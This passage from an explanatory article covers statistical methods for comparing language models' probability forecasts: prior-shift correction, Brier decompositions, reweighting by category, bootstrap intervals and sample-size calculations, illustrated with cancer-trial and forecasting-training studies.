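new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of b′ − log-odds of b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction from Bayes' theorem. The correction moves every forecast by the same amount in log-odds, so the change in probability depends on the original forecast.

If the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so all odds shrink to a quarter. A calibrated forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.2, 0.8 becomes 0.5, and 0.2 becomes 0.06.

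Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to 30 of 100 positive cases and 30 of 100 negative ones. At the same rates, in a new set with 40 positive and 160 negative cases, it gives 0.5 to 12 positive and 48 negative ones, so 20% of the cases given 0.5 are positive.

The formula works only if the distribution of forecasts within each outcome stays the same when the base rate changes. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this reasonable for many diagnoses, as in the earlier example of a disease that becomes rarer. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the probability of the outcome for a given case does not. For example, the base rate may fall because a question set contains more long shots. A calibrated forecast of 0.5 is then still calibrated, and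 the correction would make it wrong. Covariate shift is often the more natural assumption for forecasting, because the evidence comes before the outcome.

An analyst who has outcomes from both sets can check which assumption fits. If events given 0.5 still happen half the time, no correction is needed. If the observed log-odds have moved by the same amount at every stated probability, the formula applies. If neither is true, the questions may be harder or the evidence different, and the analyst has to fit a new map.

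*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a case where the formula may not be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict whether training data would cause misaligned behavior, using only examples of reasoning that led to a forecast on the correct side of 50% (a Brier score below 0.25). This kept 87% of the negative cases but only 34% of the positive ones, so positive cases made up 12% of the training set instead of their natural rate of about 25%. The formula would raise a forecast of 12% to 25%. But the remaining positive cases were the ones the original model could already recognize, so the evidence among positive cases had probably changed too.

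Log-odds can also separate a model's response to evidence from its assumed base rate. Igoe and colleagues revealed experimental results one at a time and measured how far each one moved the forecast's log-odds. A constant error from a wrong base rate cancels out in these changes. Without reasoning, the untrained Qwen3 changed its forecasts about eight times as much as the outcomes justified, while the trained version's changes were close to the right size. Random variation between answers inflates this factor, so the true one may be smaller.

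### Forecasting whether cancer trials will finish

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, October 2026) tested whether four models could predict which late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Of the 675 trials, 75.4% were completed. A constant forecast of 84.2%, the completion rate of earlier trials, had a Brier score of 0.193.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Recalibrated Brier score |
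|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.223 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek ranked trials far better than chance but scored worse than the constant forecast. It answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Platt scaling, fitted on one half of the trials and applied to the other, improved its score by 0.075. Its average forecast of 67% was eight points too low, but that accounts for only 0.007 of the gain, so most of the gain came from making extreme forecasts more moderate. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 0.094 to 0.025, so nearly three-quarters of the lead had come from DeepSeek's poorly chosen probabilities.

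Fezzi also scored the same forecasts at a different base rate by removing all stopped trials except those explicitly stopped for lack of efficacy, which raised the completion rate to 94.1%. Claude's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.931, but its Brier score of 0.089 was worse than the constant forecast's 0.057. After recalibration, all four models beat the constant forecast, with scores between 0.041 and 0.055. If the remaining stopped trials resembled those removed, the log-odds formula would raise a forecast of 50% to 84%. Only 32 stopped trials remained, so these results are less certain.

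The recalibration test shows that DeepSeek had useful information, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could predict the future. The trial records gave the actual number of patients enrolled, which tends to be low when a trial stops early. The models had also memorized many trials, and DeepSeek could give the exact registry number for 46% of them. On 136 other trials that had no enrollment numbers and whose status became final after November 2025, its AUROC was 0.57, which is not clearly better than chance.

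### Training with five scoring rules

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, tests whether the choice of reward affects what a model learns. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five strictly proper scores: the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two beta scores. One beta score gives more weight to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 50%.

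The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 used for training and 965 for testing. The model made eight forecasts for each training question, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The events happened in 27.0% of training questions and 28.5% of test questions, so a model could improve its test score by learning to give lower forecasts.

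To find the sources of the gains, the researchers used the bias-information-noise model. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed it for human forecasting tournaments in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). In the model, an event happens if the total of many pieces of evidence passes a threshold. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster picks up, noise is how much the forecasts vary for irrelevant reasons, and bias is how far they are too high or too low overall.

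The last three columns show how much each source improved the Brier score, as an estimated percentage of the original model's score. A negative number means the source made the score worse.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
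| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The logarithmic and Brier rewards improved the score by almost the same amount, and about 60% of each estimated gain came from lower bias. With the logarithmic reward, the rest came mostly from less noise, while with the Brier reward it came almost entirely from more information.

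The ECE gives a rough check on the bias estimates, because a model's average bias can't be larger than its ECE. The original model's ECE was 0.110, so its squared bias was at most 0.110² = 0.012. Correcting this bias could therefore explain at most 0.012 of the 0.021 gain from either reward.

The recalibration test can remove bias, but it can't distinguish more information from less noise, because both improve the ranking of events. Averaging repeated forecasts helps separate the two. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. In the scoring-rule study, taking the median of five forecasts raised the original model's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.742, about the same as that of a single forecast from the model trained with the logarithmic reward.

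The researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each. The average AUROC was now 0.7395 for both, and the Brier scores were 0.1651 and 0.1662. The bias-information-noise model still estimated that the Brier reward produced more information but also more noise. These effects could cancel out in the AUROC, but the evidence for them depends on an assumption of normal distributions and on only three training runs per reward. The study also did not test the models at another base rate, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in bias would carry over.

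### Studies that report too little

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models. For each prompt, it reports the change in Brier score and the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts. These figures aren't enough to fully separate a shift in confidence from a change in information, but the covariance decomposition gives some clues.

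Prompting with the question of how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases improved the Brier score by 0.014, though the improvement was not significant in the main analysis. The prompt also lowered the mean forecast from 45.3% to 42.7%. If 30% of the events happened, the lower average alone would account for 0.007, or half the gain.

A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030. It raised the variance of the forecasts by 0.028, so most of the extra variation apparently had little relation to the outcomes.

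Two other prompts, "chain of thought" and "propose-evaluate-select", produced almost the same spread of forecasts, but the Brier score was 0.044 lower with chain of thought. The mean forecast was also lower, at 43.5% compared with 47.0%. Even if none of the events had happened, this difference in means would explain only 0.032 of the gap in scores. The forecasts with chain of thought must therefore have followed the outcomes more closely on these questions.

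Some training studies compare models mainly by Brier score and ECE. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067 for the best method it used to train models on 10,000 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that the largest and most reliable gains from training a model to search for evidence were in calibration and the share of questions answered. A uniform shift in the forecasts can improve both Brier score and ECE, so they can't show whether the models learned more about individual events. The 2025 study also counts failed replies as forecasts of 50%, so part of a gain may come from fewer failed replies.

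## How is a fair comparison carried out from start to finish?

An analyst wants to know which of two models, A and B, gives better probabilities. Each model has forecast a different set of 1,000 events. Some of the events are rare, such as a government falling within a month, and 10% of these happen. The others, such as a win in a close match, happen half the time. Rare events make up 80% of A's questions and 20% of B's.

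| Events | Model | Stated | Observed | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A and B | 9% and 36.5% | 4.5% and 32% | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Coin-flip | A | 12.7% and 87.3% | 30% and 70% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Coin-flip | B | 20% and 80% | 30% and 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Both models assign the lower of their two probabilities to four-fifths of the rare events and half of the coin-flip events. They sort events equally well, but A's probabilities for coin-flip events are more extreme than the other model's.

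### The raw scores

Brier score of A = 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.112

Brier score of B = 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.192

A looks much better, although it doesn't beat B in either category. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the gap of 0.08 is more than seven times its standard error.

A skill score against each model's pooled base rate doesn't correct this either. The base rate is 18% for A's questions and 42% for B's, which gives A a skill score of 0.24 and B 0.21. B scores higher than A, 0.12 to 0.08, only when the baseline uses each category's own base rate.

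### Reweighting to a common mix

To compare the models on the same mix, the analyst gives each question a weight:

weight = category's share of the target mix / category's share of the model's own questions

If the target is half rare events and half coin flips, each of A's rare events gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of its coin flips a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For B, the two weights are the other way round. The reweighted scores and terms are then the averages of the two categories:

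| | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

B now leads by 0.01, all of it from REL. Both models have the same REL on rare events, so the gap comes from the coin flips, which contribute 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.01.

The analyst should calculate the terms within each category before averaging them. The weighted decomposition by Merkle and Hartman also works on the pooled forecasts, but it would give a RES of 0.066 and a UNC of 0.21. Both are 0.04 higher than the within-category averages because pooling counts the difference between the categories' base rates as resolution.

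Checks of discrimination and recalibration confirm the result. Both models have an AUROC of 0.74 on rare events and 0.70 on coin flips, and both would have a Brier score of 0.144 after perfect recalibration. A developer with enough past outcomes could therefore fix A by recalibrating it. Someone who has to use the models' probabilities without recalibration should choose B.

The weights don't distort calibration, because they depend only on the category, which the analyst knows before the outcome. But they reduce precision, so A's 1,000 reweighted questions are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones.

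Reweighting also assumes that A's rare events were as predictable as B's. The analyst can at least check that the base rates within each category match. If 5% of A's rare events happened but 15% of B's did, the category is too broad.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and different observed frequencies. One reason is that dividing by a baseline also rescales the penalty for a mistake. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in either category, but it lowers the skill score by 0.11 on rare events and by 0.04 on coin flips. Averaging Brier scores by category avoids this rescaling. But it doesn't establish that two sets of events were equally hard, so giving both models the same questions is still better.

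### Choosing the target mix

Before seeing the results, the analyst should choose a target mix that matches the questions the model will face in use. In the example, the choice affects only the size of B's lead, which is 0.02 times the share of coin flips. But if A had scored 0.07 on rare events, A would lead by 0.01 on those, while B would still lead by 0.02 on coin flips. B would then win on an equal mix, and A would win if 80% of the events were rare. They would tie if two-thirds were rare.

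Real models can also rank differently on one type of question than they do overall. On the newer events in the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score than Qwen 32B, 0.192 against 0.210. But on the 98 questions about politics and geopolitics, Qwen did better, averaging 0.183 against Opus's 0.222. That is a small sample, but someone who only needs political forecasts shouldn't rely on the overall ranking.

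Weighting categories equally is also a choice. ForecastBench gives market questions and data questions equal weight in its overall score. In April 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters ranked first overall, with their widest lead on market questions, while a Google DeepMind model ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that used only data questions. That leaderboard also included newer models, so the mix of questions may not be the only reason the rankings differed. By August, according to Dominus, an AI system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions too, with a Brier Index of 76.6 against 75.6.

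Equal weights can also make a score less precise. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, compared with 521 data questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a data question.

If a model has many kinds of users, no single mix of categories is right for all of them. The analyst can publish scores by category, so that readers can apply their own weights, and state the mix at which the ranking changes.

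### Calculating intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a result might have changed with other questions of the same kind. The usual way to calculate one is the bootstrap. The analyst draws questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the sample is as large as the original. The analyst then recalculates the result on this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

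The reweighted gap of 0.01 between the two models would have an interval of about −0.02 to 0.04, so these data can't show that B is better. If both models had answered the same 1,000 questions, half from each category, the interval for the paired difference would be about 0.007 to 0.013. This interval is so narrow because the two models sort every event the same way.

Real models disagree in less regular ways, but pairing still helps. Li and colleagues report intervals of 0.173 to 0.193 for Opus 4.1 and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6. These overlap, but the paired difference of 0.009 in favor of Opus 4.1 has an interval of 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero.

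The analyst should resample questions, not answers. Asking a model the same question ten times reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a new question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the effect for a test scored right or wrong, with difficulty spread evenly from very easy to impossible. Compared with one answer per question, ten reduce the standard error of the accuracy by 37%. An analyst who treated them as answers to ten different questions would claim a reduction of 68%.

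The analyst has to resample linked questions, such as several about the same election, as whole groups, keeping every question in each group drawn. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this automatically. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a more cautious version, the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples within the groups as well.

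The right groups to resample depend on the subject. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how other models' training will turn out. For some tests, the researchers resampled whole families of related models. Claude Opus 5's skill score was 0.03 higher than that of a specialized statistical method on 147 shared questions, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.11, which includes zero.

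Resampling whole groups instead of single items can change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) evaluates research ideas written by language models, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling by group made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but a closer result might have changed. Li and colleagues resampled markets one at a time, and their interval for the difference between the two Opus models would include zero if it were about 13% wider.

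Every resample needs its own base rates, REL, RES and UNC, because all of them vary with the questions drawn. REL and RES also need a correction, because chance inflates both in the original sample and repeated questions inflate them further in each resample. As a result, their intervals tend to extend too high. All four intervals that Li and colleagues report for these terms extend further above the estimate than below it. A simple remedy is to center each interval on the bias-corrected estimate and use the resamples only for the spread.

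An interval reflects only the random variation that the analyst simulated. Merkle and Hartman report a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050 for the difference in resolution between two forecasting systems. Their resamples reordered the answer options but always used the same 76 questions. The interval therefore doesn't show whether the difference would hold on other questions.

### How many questions are needed?

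The number of shared questions needed to detect a true difference δ in Brier score is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the paired difference on a single question. The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each event has a 50% chance and the models' forecasts are 15 percentage points apart, the variance formula from Foresight Arena gives

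V = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.0225

n = 7.85 × 0.0225/0.01² ≈ 1,770

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get about 1,400 because they use a one-sided test of whether an agent is better than the market.

The same formula shows what small tests can detect. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a live test of the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, on 64 prediction markets. The system's developers said this was too few to distinguish it from the market. If its forecasts were typically 15 points from the market price, the smallest difference that 64 independent markets could reliably reveal would be about 0.05.

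Correlated outcomes raise the number. If the questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of r, the analyst has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the analyst needs about 5,300 questions. If the correlation is 1, each group counts as a single question, and the analyst needs 1,770 groups.

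Results on questions about the same passage can be strongly correlated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

When comparing forecasts, correlated outcomes matter most if one model gives consistently higher or lower probabilities than the other on the linked questions. If model A gives higher probabilities than model B to ten events that would all follow from the same election result, that one result decides all ten comparisons. Much of the effect of luck cancels out if A's probabilities are higher on five of the events and lower on the other five.

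More questions don't help if they all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of coin flips in which a hidden event with 50% odds sets the chance of heads on every flip to either two-thirds or one-third. An honest forecaster who doesn't know the hidden outcome says 50% each time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler says two-thirds each time and scores about 0.22 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.33 if it is one-third. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, whether there are a thousand flips or a million. Resampling the flips would give a narrow interval even though the result depended on a single event.

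Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates, so that no single election or pandemic affects all of them. With ten independent periods and many flips in each, the gambler would need to guess right in at least eight to beat the honest forecaster. The chance of that is about 5%.

### Luck and skill in prediction tournaments

MacKay also analyzes how often the better forecaster wins, starting with a case where every event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster always knows this probability, and a rival is always off by ten percentage points. The rival's expected Brier score is worse by 0.01, but luck moves the rival's score on a single question by about 0.1.

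| Questions | Typical effect of luck on the average | Chance that the rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2% |

A real tournament has many entrants, so finishing first is weaker evidence of skill. If twenty such rivals take part and their errors point in random directions, the same approximation gives the perfect forecaster about a 3% chance of finishing first after 100 questions and about a 63% chance after 400.

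Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so MacKay also derives a limit that doesn't require them. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, luck changes the difference between their average scores by at most d/√N over N independent questions. With d = 0.1 and N = 100, the limit is 0.01. MacKay therefore suggests that a forecaster who wins by more than 0.02 is almost certainly the better one.

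This rule rarely credits the wrong forecaster, but it misses many real differences. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by ten points, the expected margin is 0.01, and the actual margin exceeds 0.02 in only about 16% of tournaments with 100 questions. The rule also has to change with the number of questions and how far apart the forecasts are.

MacKay applied it to football forecasting tournaments held by the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002. In the two tournaments that used the Brier score, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart. MacKay concludes that both winners probably got lucky, and that the leading forecasters could be ranked only to within three to five places.

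When analysts compare many models, the largest difference they find is often partly luck. *evalci* adjusts for this by testing every pair of models together, not only the pairs a researcher might choose to report.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to check a claim that one model is better calibrated than another:

- the base rate and number of questions in each category, and the target mix
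- the distribution of stated probabilities for each model
- REL, RES and UNC with intervals, and what the analyst resampled
- the score of a baseline forecast on the same questions
- a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC
- the scores of all models after recalibration on other data

Published studies often report only part of this. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports calibration and discrimination alongside the Brier score, so readers can see that its stronger models tended to be better at both. Li and colleagues report a baseline, scores by category and paired differences with intervals, but they decompose only one model's score and don't give base rates by category or recalibrated scores.

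For event forecasts, base rates come from the questions, so they are the same for every model that answers them. The baseline can be the past rate for the question's category or a market price. The report should state when each model made its forecasts, whether it saw market prices, and how the analyst treated missing forecasts. It should also explain how the questions were worded, because reversing a question changes its base rate.

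For self-reports, the base rate is each model's accuracy, so the report has to give it separately for every model and category. Reweighting to a common mix of topics doesn't make the accuracies equal, so UNC still differs between the models. The natural baseline is a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy in the category. AUROC is more useful than RES for comparing the models, but it still depends on question difficulty and lucky guesses. Readers therefore need to know how many answer options there were, what scale the models used to state their confidence, and how often the grader was wrong about each model's answers.
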